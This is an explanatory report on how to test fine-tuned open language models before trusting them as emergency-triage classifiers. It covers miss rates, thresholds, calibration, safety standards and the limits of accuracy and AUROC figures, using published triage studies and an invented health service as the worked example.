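# Fine-tuned open models as safety-critical components: the testing needed before they are trusted

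## What a fine-tuned open model is and when it becomes safety-critical

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. What it learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run under a licence. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are families of open models, and the smaller models in each family run on an office computer or a phone. Developers do not usually release the training text with the weights, so an organisation can inspect every weight without knowing what text the model learned from.

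An organisation can take one of these models, train it further on its own examples and use it to sort messages, calls or sensor readings into "emergency" and "not an emergency". If this sorting determines whether people get help, the model has become a safety-critical component, meaning a part whose failure can lead to death or serious injury. Most of the published tests come from emergency medicine, where nurses and dispatchers have long done the same sorting themselves.

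### Fine-tuning and quantization

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. For an emergency classifier each example pairs a message with the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's answers come closer to the right ones. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. If W is the grid of weights in one part of the model, LoRA replaces it with

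W + (α/r) · B·A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, training touches 131,072 numbers where full fine-tuning would touch 16.8 million, so under 1%.

Those few numbers can change a model a great deal. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) trained eight open models of 1 to 8 billion weights on about 1,250 past hospital triage cases. The models had to predict each patient's Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 means that the patient needs immediate lifesaving treatment. The smallest Llama model matched the recorded level in 29% of test cases before this training, 61% after LoRA and 65% after full fine-tuning. One of the Qwen models did better with LoRA (65.5%) than with full fine-tuning (62%). The best LoRA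 models also beat two commercial models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the commercial models were given only written instructions and no training cases. These percentages don't measure missed emergencies, because the errors include patients rated too urgent as well as patients rated not urgent enough.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision. Weights are commonly 16-bit numbers, and quantization often reduces them to 4 bits, so each can take only 16 values instead of 65,536. In *Own your AI*, a Google tutorial, Ballantyne, Mayes and Quan (2025) shrink a small Gemma model this way from over 1 GB to under 300 MB and call the effect on performance minimal "for many tasks". Their own task is translating text into emoji. Quantization can change some of a model's answers, so testing for emergencies needs to be done on the compressed version.

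QLoRA combines the two techniques. It keeps the original weights quantized while training the added ones, so one person with one graphics card can do the whole job. A developer who goes by ajvikram fine-tuned a Qwen model of 4 billion weights this way and published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *emergency-triage-4b-gguf*. The model reads a free-text incident report and returns a severity from "critical" to "low", along with the resources to send. Training took about eight minutes on 500 examples. The developer wrote 52 of them by hand and generated the other 448 with a larger model. Quantization reduced the file from 7.6 GB to 2.4 GB, and the model runs offline on a Raspberry Pi or a recent iPhone.

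### From text to an alarm

A language model produces text, so using one as a classifier requires a way to turn that text into a decision. The simplest way is to ask for a label, as Zhang and colleagues did when they instructed their models to return a level from 1 to 5. A bare label leaves little to adjust if the model turns out to miss too much, so the organisation needs a score to make that adjustment.

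Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a number, and a higher number makes the word more likely. A developer can take the number for "emergency", z₁, and the number for "harmless", z₂, and turn the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Another common method replaces the model's last layer with a small one that has two outputs, and the same formula applies to those. Either way, the classifier raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold chosen by the organisation. A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of an emergency. Checking this requires comparing the scores with what happened to the patients.

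Take an invented health service that covers five regions and receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are emergencies. Suppose that at some threshold its classifier sorts a month's messages like this:

| | Real emergency | Harmless message | Measure across the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 correct alarms | 4,950 false alarms | Positive predictive value: 900 ÷ 5,850 = 15% |
| **Not flagged** | 100 misses | 94,050 correctly left alone | |
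| **Measure down the column** | Sensitivity: 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | Specificity: 94,050 ÷ 99,000 = 95% | Base rate: 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1% |

A miss is a real emergency that the classifier does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that it flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses, here 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real emergencies, and the base rate is the share of all incoming cases that are real emergencies. Accuracy, the figure developers quote most, is the share of all cases that the classifier sorts correctly, here just under 95%.

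The positive predictive value is much lower than the other figures because emergencies are rare. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless messages, producing 4,950 false alarms, and correctly flags 90% of the 1,000 emergencies, producing only 900 true ones. If one message in ten were an emergency, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

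Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might cut the misses from 100 to 20 but raise the false alarms from 4,950 to 14,850. Staff would then have to deal with 15,830 flagged messages a month, up from 5,850. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a classifier with better scores.

A classifier can agree with the right answers more often overall and still miss more emergencies, so the two measures need separate names. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, before any fine-tuning, on about 350 records from a children's emergency department. The model disagreed with the nurse's urgency level in 59% of cases when it read the raw triage notes and in 52% when it read short summaries. But with the summaries, under-triage, which means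 giving a case a lower urgency than it needs (in this study, lower than the nurse gave), rose from 6% of cases to 21%.

### What an organisation gains and what it takes on

Privacy is the first reason hospitals give. A commercial model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so using one means sending patient data outside the hospital, which Zhang and colleagues note raises questions under American and European privacy law. They also cite recurring fees, dependence on the vendor and network delay. A model on the hospital's own machines avoids the per-message fee and keeps working when the internet connection fails, which is valuable in itself for an emergency service. The hardware does not have to be specialized. The 7-billion-weight model that Aljohani and colleagues tested took less than a second per patient on the raw notes.

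For safety, the bigger attraction may be that a downloaded model changes only when its owner changes it, which Aljohani and colleagues call "version-controlled reproducibility". A vendor can update or withdraw a hosted model, and the customer's test results then describe a model that is no longer running. Aljohani and colleagues also complain that commercial models often give different answers to the same input, but running a model locally does not automatically fix this. The instructions for ajvikram's model recommend a temperature of 0.3, and any temperature above zero normally makes the choice of words partly random, so the model could give the same report a different severity on a second run.

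In exchange, the organisation has no supplier to hold responsible and, more importantly, none that has done the testing. The Qwen model that ajvikram's is built on comes with the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that supplies the work "as is", without warranty, and makes the user responsible for judging whether it suits the purpose. Cloud vendors limit their liability too, so a general-purpose commercial model differs only in degree. The difference is greater with a finished dispatch product, whose supplier built it for emergencies and can at least answer questions about how it performs in them. Alibaba built a general model, and the person who fine-tuned it may have had eight minutes of computing time and no emergency records. If the organisation doesn't measure how many emergencies the fine-tuned model misses, quite possibly nobody will.

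### When the flag decides who gets help

Whether a model is safety-critical depends on how it is used, not on anything in the model file. The invented health service could use the same file, with the same threshold, in two ways. In the first, nurses read every message, with the flagged ones at the top of the queue. A miss then moves the patient down the queue, which could mean a delay of ten minutes on a quiet night and hours on a bad one. In the second, flagged messages go to a dispatcher and all the others receive an automatic reply with advice on self-care. A miss then means that nobody sends an ambulance, which happens to 100 people a month at the threshold in the table. False alarms can also do harm where ambulances are few, because a crew on a needless call cannot answer a real one.

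A model that only sorts a queue can also lead to part of it being ignored, even if the software doesn't change. Nurses who find the bottom of the queue harmless week after week may stop reading that far when they are busy.

US emergency call centres are now making choices of this sort. In December, Carey's *Survey* (2026) reported on the trade site EMS1 that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) put the share at two thirds, citing research by APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications, and RapidSOS, which supplies the centres with technology. The two articles appear to describe the same survey. If so, the figures probably differ because one article counts "exploring"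 more loosely. Both figures cover AI of every kind, so neither is an estimate of how many centres run a fine-tuned open model.

The respondents in Carey's article wanted AI to begin with routine tasks, and named call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Handling non-emergency calls is less routine than it sounds. Before software can take these calls from humans, something has to judge that they are not emergencies, and if that judgement is wrong, an emergency is missed. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reports that AI tools cut the volume of non-emergency calls by up to 40% at one centre, Jeffcom 911, and by 36% on average at another, in Monterey County. These percentages measure relief for the staff, not how often emergencies were missed.

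The usual safeguard is a human who approves what the machine proposes. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, describes AI in call centres as a decision-support tool for staff. Intrado (2026), a supplier of 911 technology, says in the announcement of its yearly industry report that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident "without explicit human authorization". This rule works better against false alarms than against misses, because a human can reject a message that was wrongly flagged but may have nothing to review when an emergency isn't flagged. The ban on closing incidents also helps only if somebody has opened one.

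A model labelled as decision support may still be safety-critical. The page for ajvikram's model describes it as decision support and "not a replacement for trained dispatchers". But the page also offers the model for remote places with little or no connection, and one of its sample incidents is a collapsed hiker eight miles from the nearest road, with no phone service and no dispatcher for the model to support. The page states that the model is a prototype and that a production version would need more than 40,000 training examples. It lists speeds on several devices and a final evaluation loss of 0.52, which measures how closely the model's predicted text fits a set of reference answers, but it does not give the share of emergencies that the model recognises.

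A hobby project from the war in Ukraine shows even more plainly that whether a model is safety-critical depends on its use. *Air Raid Threat Reporter* (ALERTua, 2024) is a program that sends each message from air-raid channels on Telegram to a language model on the user's own machine. The model judges whether the message contains an actual threat to the user's city, and the program forwards those that do to a separate chat. The model appears to work from written instructions, without fine-tuning, since users can swap in another base model or another city. The filtered chat is a convenience for someone who still follows the original channels, but someone who has muted them to sleep depends on the model for the warning, even though the code and the error rate, whatever that is, are the same for both.

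The invented health service is in much the same position. The counts in the table are assumed, and nobody has measured the real ones for the service's model. The service has only the developer's advertised claim, "97% accurate on 2,000 test messages", which does not separate misses from false alarms. It has also not yet decided what will happen to messages the model doesn't flag.

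## Deciding what the classifier may decide and how often it may miss

The invented health service has to decide what will happen to unflagged messages before it tests anything, because that determines how many misses it can accept. Engineers who build aircraft controls and chemical plants work in the same order. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists testing as the sixth of eight steps in a safety assessment, after hazard analysis, risk assessment, safeguards and written safety requirements, so that the testers have something to test against.

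### Writing down the decision

Suppose the service will send flagged messages to a dispatcher and answer the rest automatically. The classifier then decides whether a dispatcher reads a message now or the sender gets advice without any human reading it. A project plan would more likely call this task "detecting emergencies", which doesn't mention that someone could die because no human read their message.

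A miss harms the patient, possibly more than having no message service would. Someone with chest pain who is advised to rest may decide not to phone for an ambulance. A false alarm mostly harms the next patient waiting for the same dispatcher, and that patient's record won't show that a false alarm caused the delay.

The service also has to write down the conditions in which it may use the classifier. It might limit use to text messages about a person's current symptoms, sent from the five regions in languages that the service has tested. This would exclude photographs, voice notes and messages forwarded from a neighbouring service. The National Academies call such conditions the operational domain and point out that a learned model used to check whether a case falls inside the domain will make errors too. A language detector may accept a message that mixes two languages. Conditions that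 a simple rule can check, such as whether the message has an attachment, are therefore more dependable.

### A short hazard analysis

A hazard is a "potential source of harm", in the definition used by ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, and this document, usually known as TR 5469, is their technical report on AI in safety systems. A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, how, and who would suffer. For the health service, a short one might look like this:

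| Hazard | How it could arise | Who comes to harm | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency goes unflagged | A man writes that his wife is "talking funny and dropping things", but the training examples of strokes all contain the word "stroke" | The wife | The man gets self-care advice, and nobody reads his message |
| A harmless message raises a flag | A student asks about heart attacks for an essay | The next patient in the dispatcher's queue | The dispatcher reads the message and closes it |
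| A correct flag waits unread | Flags arrive faster than dispatchers can open them | The patient in the message | The flag stays in the queue |
| The classifier gives no score | The server crashes on a Saturday night | Anyone who writes before it restarts | Nurses read the messages, if somebody has arranged for this |
| A message falls outside the conditions | A parent sends a photo of a rash with no text | The child | A nurse looks at it, if the software recognises that it can't score it |

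Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Under the counts assumed earlier, unflagged emergencies occur 100 times a month and some are fatal, so they deserve the most attention. Unread flags are easier to overlook, because any test of the classifier alone would count them as successes. They also become more common as false alarms increase, so false alarms are a safety problem too.

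The analysis should produce requirements that somebody can check, such as "No message without a score receives an automatic reply" and "The classifier misses at most N of every 100 emergencies," where N still has to be set.

### Usage levels, and a standard that isn't out yet

How much evidence the classifier needs depends partly on how close it is to the safety function, here getting a human to respond to an emergency in time. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), a word-for-word adoption of TR 5469, sets out six usage levels. They were written for electrical and programmable safety systems in general, so the health service examples below are analogies.

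| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the health service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The classifier determines who gets an automatic reply |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions automatically | A model looks for faults in the message gateway and alerts an engineer |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts keyword rules, which then sort the messages |
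| B2 | Helps only in development, and no automatic decision is possible | A model suggests wording for the nurses' checklist |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Nurses read every message in time, and the classifier only changes the order |
| D | Stays outside, with enough separation that it can't affect the safety function | A model on a separate machine compiles monthly statistics |

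Level C covers AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would still leave the risk acceptable. Sorting the queue fits Level C only while the nurses would reach every emergency in time without the classifier. If they stop reading the bottom of the queue, the classifier has in effect moved to A1.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives a worked example of level D. Its models forecast how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, and operators see the forecast. An independent emergency shutdown closes the valves once the gas is concentrated enough to burn, whatever the models predict. Level D may be a generous reading, because the operators are meant to use the forecasts to avoid a shutdown, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text's example of level C is AI that changes how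 often a safety system has to act. But the shutdown does protect the ship from a bad forecast, because a sensor and a fixed limit are enough to recognise the danger. No sensor can recognise danger in a written message, and the closest equivalent is a nurse who reads it.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. In class I, developers can follow existing safety standards in full. In class II, those standards leave gaps, but developers can identify additional methods to fill them. In class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough, so there is no accepted route at any level from A1 to C. According to the report, deep learning models, which include language models, are more likely to fall in class II or III than in class I. A language model that returns one score for one narrow question, and whose errors the service can count on its own messages, could plausibly belong in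 class II, but the service would have to make that argument itself. At levels A1 to C, the model also may not keep learning while in use, a condition that a downloaded model with frozen weights meets.

The report is guidance, so nobody can certify a classifier against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 in its project entry *Artificial intelligence* as requirements for AI within safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Part 2 is guidance, according to the proposal listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 contains examples, and voting on its committee draft closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). Flehmig and colleagues also describe TS 22440 as under development and found no existing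 standard on the subject. TS 22440 remains unpublished, so a supplier who advertises compliance with it today is referring to a draft.

### Why the IEC 61508 bands fit badly

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and industries such as carmaking and rail have their own versions of it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that rarely has to act, each level is a band for the probability that it fails when needed:

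- SIL 1: between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100
- SIL 2: between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000
- SIL 3: between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000
- SIL 4: between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000

The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and that an aircraft's electronic flight controls would need SIL 4.

The invented classifier's miss rate of 10% is at the edge of SIL 1 in the bands for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The health service receives 1,000 emergencies a month, so a supplier who used those bands to advertise the classifier as SIL 1 would be using the wrong measure. For frequent demands, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, but the classifier would miss about 100 emergencies a month.

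The deeper problem, whatever the unit, is that engineers calculate these probabilities mainly from random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks after working a thousand times. If two relays each fail independently once in 100 demands, both fail on the same demand only once in 10,000, which is why redundancy is a good way to reach a higher level.

A classifier's misses are systematic. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to a cause. Only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove such a failure. If the service runs the classifier without randomness and it misses "talking funny and dropping things" today, it will miss the same words tomorrow. A second copy of the model will miss them too, so two copies have the same miss rate as one.

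IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures through rules on how engineers specify, write and check software. To follow those rules, engineers need a specification to check the software against. For a learned component, the data take the place of the specification, and the National Academies point out that the data can never cover every possible input.

A miss rate is still worth measuring. The classifier may be fixed, but the messages vary, so the share of emergencies it misses is a valid average for one mix of messages, though not for another. The National Academies explain that learning methods tend to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and that error rates go up when rare cases become common. If the classifier is poor at recognising carbon monoxide poisoning, its miss rate will rise in the first cold week of winter without any change in the software.

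### Deriving the threshold from costs

The service can work out where to set the alarm by comparing the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a message is an emergency. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p · C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false

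which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A dispatcher should then read even a message that has a 98% chance of being harmless.

A ratio of 100 to 1 sounds cautious, but it isn't especially cautious when emergencies are rare. The earlier table had 100 misses and 4,950 false alarms a month, against 20 and 14,850 at the lower threshold. With a false alarm as the unit of cost, the totals are:

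- higher threshold: 100 × 100 + 4,950 = 14,950
- lower threshold: 20 × 100 + 14,850 = 16,850

So if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the service should accept the 100 misses. The lower threshold prevents 80 misses but adds 9,900 false alarms, about 124 for each miss prevented, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 124 times as harmful. Many people would set the ratio far higher when a miss could mean a death and a false alarm takes five minutes of a dispatcher's time. But those five minutes do more harm as the queue grows, because a patient with a real emergency may be waiting in it. The formula uses fixed values for both harms, so the service should recalculate them for its busiest hours.

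Researchers sometimes use a cruder score to treat some errors as worse than others. Besides exact agreement, Zhang and colleagues reported a "range accuracy" that also counts a triage level as correct if it is one step too urgent, but never if it is not urgent enough. This penalises under-triage, but placing a patient one level too low counts the same as placing them three levels too low.

The 1% rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often emergencies happen. For example, about one in 100 messages that score around 0.01 should be an emergency. A classifier can rank messages very well and still be badly calibrated.

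The mix of training examples is a common cause. Suppose the developer trained the classifier on equal numbers of emergencies and harmless messages, but only 1% of the service's messages are emergencies. If nothing else differs, dividing the odds implied by the score by 99 gives the real odds. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 1%, and a score of 0.01 means about one in 10,000. A service that set its threshold at a score of 0.01 would send its dispatchers far too many false alarms. Scores that are too low are more dangerous. If 3% of messages that score 0.005 are emergencies, messages with that score should be flagged, but the threshold misses them.

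Hospital data can also have an unusual mix of urgency levels. In the 2,083 cases that Zhang and colleagues used, 54% of patients were at the two most urgent levels and none were at the least urgent. A model trained on those cases would need its scores recalibrated before a service used it on messages from the general public.

### An absolute limit or present practice

The cost rule tells the service what to do with each message, but it puts no cap on the total number of misses. One way to set a cap is to start from the harm that the service is prepared to tolerate. If D is the highest tolerable number of deaths a year from misses, N the number of emergencies a year and q the share of misses that end in a death which prompt help would have prevented, then

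highest tolerable miss rate = D / (N · q)

With 12,000 emergencies a year, one preventable death in every 50 misses and a limit of six deaths a year, the maximum miss rate is 6 / (12,000 × 0.02) = 2.5%, or 25 misses a month. These inputs, like the service, are invented. If one miss in ten were fatal, the maximum would drop to 0.5%. Clinicians can estimate q from past cases, but D depends on how much risk is tolerable, and the National Academies write that defining this takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. Few managers will want to sign a document that sets a limit of six deaths a year, but if they choose a threshold without such a limit, they still accept an unknown number of deaths.

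The other yardstick is present practice, which means the classifier may miss emergencies no more often than the current service does. Safety engineers know a version of this as GAMAB, short for the French for "globally at least as good", and the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists it among the accepted criteria for judging risk. The same list includes ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the service to reduce the risk further, even after meeting a limit, if it can do so at reasonable cost.

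Staff often get triage wrong, so present practice is a low standard to match. Aljohani and colleagues cite a study in which staff assigned the correct triage level in only 34.1% of children's emergency visits. They also cite a study of adults in which about 32% of triage levels were wrong and staff recognised only about 66% of high-acuity patients, those who needed care most urgently. For triage before patients reach a hospital, Zhang and colleagues cite a review that found under-triage rates of 14 to 34% and over-triage rates of 12 to 31%. The 66% is the closest of these figures to a sensitivity, and applied to the health service it would allow 340 misses a month. The 34.1% is a poor measure of missed emergencies because the remaining visits include children whom staff rated too urgent.

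Supporters of this yardstick can argue that an absolute limit that no human meets would exclude a classifier that saves lives. If nurses now take six hours to reach some messages, rejecting the classifier also harms patients. ISO/IEC lend this argument some support by defining tolerable risk with reference to the current state of the art, and the National Academies warn that setting tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation.

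The case for an absolute limit is that comparing the software with the nurses it replaces would set a very easy standard at a bad service, such as an understaffed one that misses a third of its emergencies. Human errors also vary from nurse to nurse and shift to shift, so a patient who writes again may reach someone who understands, whereas a classifier that fails on a particular phrase fails for every patient who uses it.

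The published human figures are also a poor guide to the service's own practice, because they mostly describe patients whom staff could see and examine. A patient placed too low in a hospital queue is still in the building, where a nurse may notice that he is getting worse. A fair comparison would cover the whole period from the first message to the arrival of help, including every recheck that patients get today.

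A classifier's measured sensitivity also depends on who supplied the right answers. Aljohani and colleagues tested their models against the levels nurses had assigned, which they acknowledge are not a perfect gold standard. Suppose nurses recognise 66% of real emergencies and a classifier flags 90% of those. It has then flagged 59% of all real emergencies, plus an unknown share of the 34% that the nurses missed. Its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 93%, so we can't tell from the 90% figure whether it recognises more emergencies than the nurses do.

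The service is better off using both standards, with the absolute limit as the one it won't relax. Comparing the classifier with present practice, measured on the service's own past messages, then shows whether it would make anything worse. A limit of 25 misses a month rules out the threshold in the table, which gives 100, but allows the lower threshold, which gives 20. At five minutes a message, dispatchers would then spend about 1,300 hours a month on flagged messages, compared with 8,300 hours if staff read everything. The saving is attractive but rests on assumed counts, and showing that the real miss rate is below 2.5% takes many labelled emergencies. Until the service has them, nurses should keep reading every message, and the classifier may decide only the order in which they read them.

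## What a single benchmark figure leaves out

The developer of the health service's model advertises it as "97% accurate on 2,000 test messages". These messages are a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers for comparing models, and the model got 60 of them wrong. How bad that is depends on how many of the messages were emergencies. If 1% were, as in the service's own inbox, the model could have missed all 20 emergencies, raised 40 false alarms and still scored 97%. If half were, it missed at most 60 of the 1,000 emergencies.

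Suppose the service asks for the counts, and the developer replies that the model flagged 18 of the test's 20 emergencies and 58 of its 1,980 harmless messages. The model's sensitivity on the test was therefore 90% and its specificity 97%, although 20 emergencies are too few to measure sensitivity well.

### Accuracy when emergencies are rare

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate:

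accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

For the health service, accuracy is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.97, or 96.9%. Sensitivity contributes only 0.9 percentage points, so a model that missed every emergency would still be 96.0% accurate.

If the model does as well in a real month as it did on the test, it will miss 100 of the 1,000 emergencies, four times the limit of 25. It will also raise 2,970 false alarms, so only 900 of the 3,870 flagged messages dispatchers receive, or 23%, will be real emergencies.

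A program that never raises an alarm would be 99% accurate on the same messages, two points better than the developer's model, but would miss everyone it was meant to detect. A low miss rate can be just as uninformative. In *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing tissue samples, one open model labelled only 3.3% of the cancerous or precancerous samples harmless, the lowest share of any open model tested, but it did so by labelling 89.9% of the harmless samples malignant or borderline.

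On a test with equal numbers of emergencies and harmless messages, 97% of the alarms from the developer's model would be correct, compared with 23% in the service's inbox. A buyer is better off asking for sensitivity and specificity separately, then using them with the local base rate to calculate what share of alarms would be correct.

### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

Developers who know that accuracy is misleading often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of harmless cases flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing or giving every message the same score gives 0.5. The base rate does not affect the AUROC.

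But the service has to run its classifier at one threshold, and the AUROC averages over all of them, including many that nobody would use. The limit of 2.5% misses requires a sensitivity of 97.5%. If the scores of emergencies and of harmless messages both follow bell curves of the same width, the share of harmless messages flagged at that sensitivity is

Φ(1.96 − √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 99,000 harmless messages a month, the formula gives:

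| AUROC | Harmless messages flagged | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 64% | about 64,000 |
| 0.95 | 36% | about 35,000 |
| 0.99 | 9% | about 9,000 |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so the service should count the false alarms in its own data. Still, the table gives an idea of how much work even a figure of 0.95 could leave for the dispatchers. In a systematic review covering many kinds of AI triage, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies from adult emergency departments and got 0.874, close to the figure in the table's top row. They conclude that such a figure does not establish that a system performs better at the thresholds clinicians would use, or that it is ready for use on patients.

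Easy cases can also inflate the AUROC. A classifier might score 0.87 on messages that are hard to tell apart. If the developer doubles the number of harmless messages by adding ones that no classifier could get wrong, such as requests to change an appointment, the AUROC rises to 0.935, the average of 0.87 and 1, even though the classifier is no better at the hard messages.

A model with a high AUROC can also have badly calibrated scores. *TrialJev* (2026) reports tests of a commercial model, Jev, on matching patients to clinical trials. Jev's AUROC was 0.88, but its decisions were right in only 64% of 6,975 patient–trial pairs. After the researchers corrected its scores using separate development data, 81% of its decisions were right.

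### Two fine-tuned models that beat commercial ones

The published results for fine-tuned open models in hospital triage look encouraging at first. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best one, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, matched the recorded urgency level in 66% of cases, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on about 117,000 records from a children's hospital, which cut its disagreement with the nurses from 52% to 26% on 353 test records. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, disagreed with the nurses on 57%. The fine-tuned model also coped fairly well without the vital signs, with its disagreement rising to 30%.

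A buyer also needs to know which errors remain. The results of Aljohani and colleagues look different when the errors are split up:

| Model | Any disagreement | Under-triage | High-risk patients rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 51.7% | 20.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen, after fine-tuning | 25.9% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| BERT, after fine-tuning | 29.3% | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

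The last column counts patients whom the nurse put at level 2, the level for high-risk cases, but the model put at level 3 or a less urgent level. Fine-tuning nearly halved these errors, but the fine-tuned Qwen model still made about 22, compared with about 8 for GPT-4o and about 15 for BERT, a much smaller and older open language model.

GPT-4o rated half of the children too urgent, so it isn't clearly the better model. A fair comparison would adjust both models until they raised the same number of false alarms and then count each model's misses.

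The percentages in the last column are shares of all test records, not miss rates. The 22 errors would mean that the model missed 31% of the children at level 2 if there were 70 of them among the 353 tested, but only 15% if there were 150. A buyer needs to know how many children were at level 2 to interpret the 6.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also published confusion matrices for two of their models, which show how many patients at each true urgency level the model assigned to each level. The test set had 33 patients at level 1, the most urgent. An open Mistral model, fine-tuned with LoRA, put 8 of them at level 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put none at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 3 at level 3. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning may help with the sickest patients, but they note that both models did poorly and that 33 patients is a small sample.

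How many patients count as missed depends on which levels trigger an alarm. If the resuscitation team is called only for level 1, the Mistral model would have called it for 8 of the 33 patients. If levels 1 and 2 both trigger the alarm, a level-1 patient placed at level 2 isn't a miss, and Sonnet missed 3 of the 33.

Range accuracy, which forgives an answer one level too urgent but never one that is too mild, has an odd property. A program that answered "level 2" for everyone would be right for all the patients at levels 2 and 3, who make up 91% of the 2,083 cases. The best model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, scored 83%. (One passage in the paper treats level 2 as acceptable for a level-1 patient too, contrary to its own definition. On that reading the program would score 99%.)

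### Which patients were in the test

Mild cases are almost absent from the same data, with only 12 patients at level 4 and none at level 5. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues took each patient's history from a hospital discharge note, which people sent straight home don't normally get. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) uses the same hospital database and has a similar mix, with 60% of its 10,030 cases at the two most urgent levels. Data made up mostly of urgent cases can't show how many false alarms a service that answers the public would get.

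Zhang and colleagues also excluded patients marked as deceased. A correct triage decision may have mattered most for some of these patients. Excluding them could have improved or worsened the results, because they may have been easy to recognise as very ill.

Aljohani and colleagues excluded the most urgent patients, level 1, from the children's hospital data because those children usually bypass ordinary triage. They also excluded children who came mainly for mental health reasons. From about 117,600 visits, they then selected 353 with a meaningful complaint, vital signs, examination findings and medical history. A parent typing on a phone would not supply examination findings. The researchers wanted a controlled comparison between models, and they say the results are probably an upper bound for everyday notes.

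Discharge notes may also make the task easier, because a doctor writes them at the end of the stay, knowing things that the triage nurse didn't. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Kanhere and Narasimhan (2026) tested how six language models handle information that arrives gradually. They gave the models 475 conversations between nurses and patients, cut off at five successive points, and every model did worse than on completed records. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.30 and three clinicians scored 0.89 to 0.93. The gap is very large, though its exact size may not hold for real conversations, because another model wrote 425 of those used in the test.

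### Whose answer counts as correct

Aljohani and colleagues asked emergency doctors to check the urgency levels that nurses had assigned, which the test used as the right answers. The doctors agreed with 74 of the first 100. A model that always agreed with the doctors would have disagreed with the nurses in 26% of those cases, about as often as the fine-tuned Qwen model did across the whole test. So the Qwen model could be nearly as good as the doctors, or it could have learned the nurses' habits and added errors of its own. The researchers say that nurses at their hospital rate more than a quarter of level-3 patients as too urgent, and that a model trained on the nurses' decisions may do the same.

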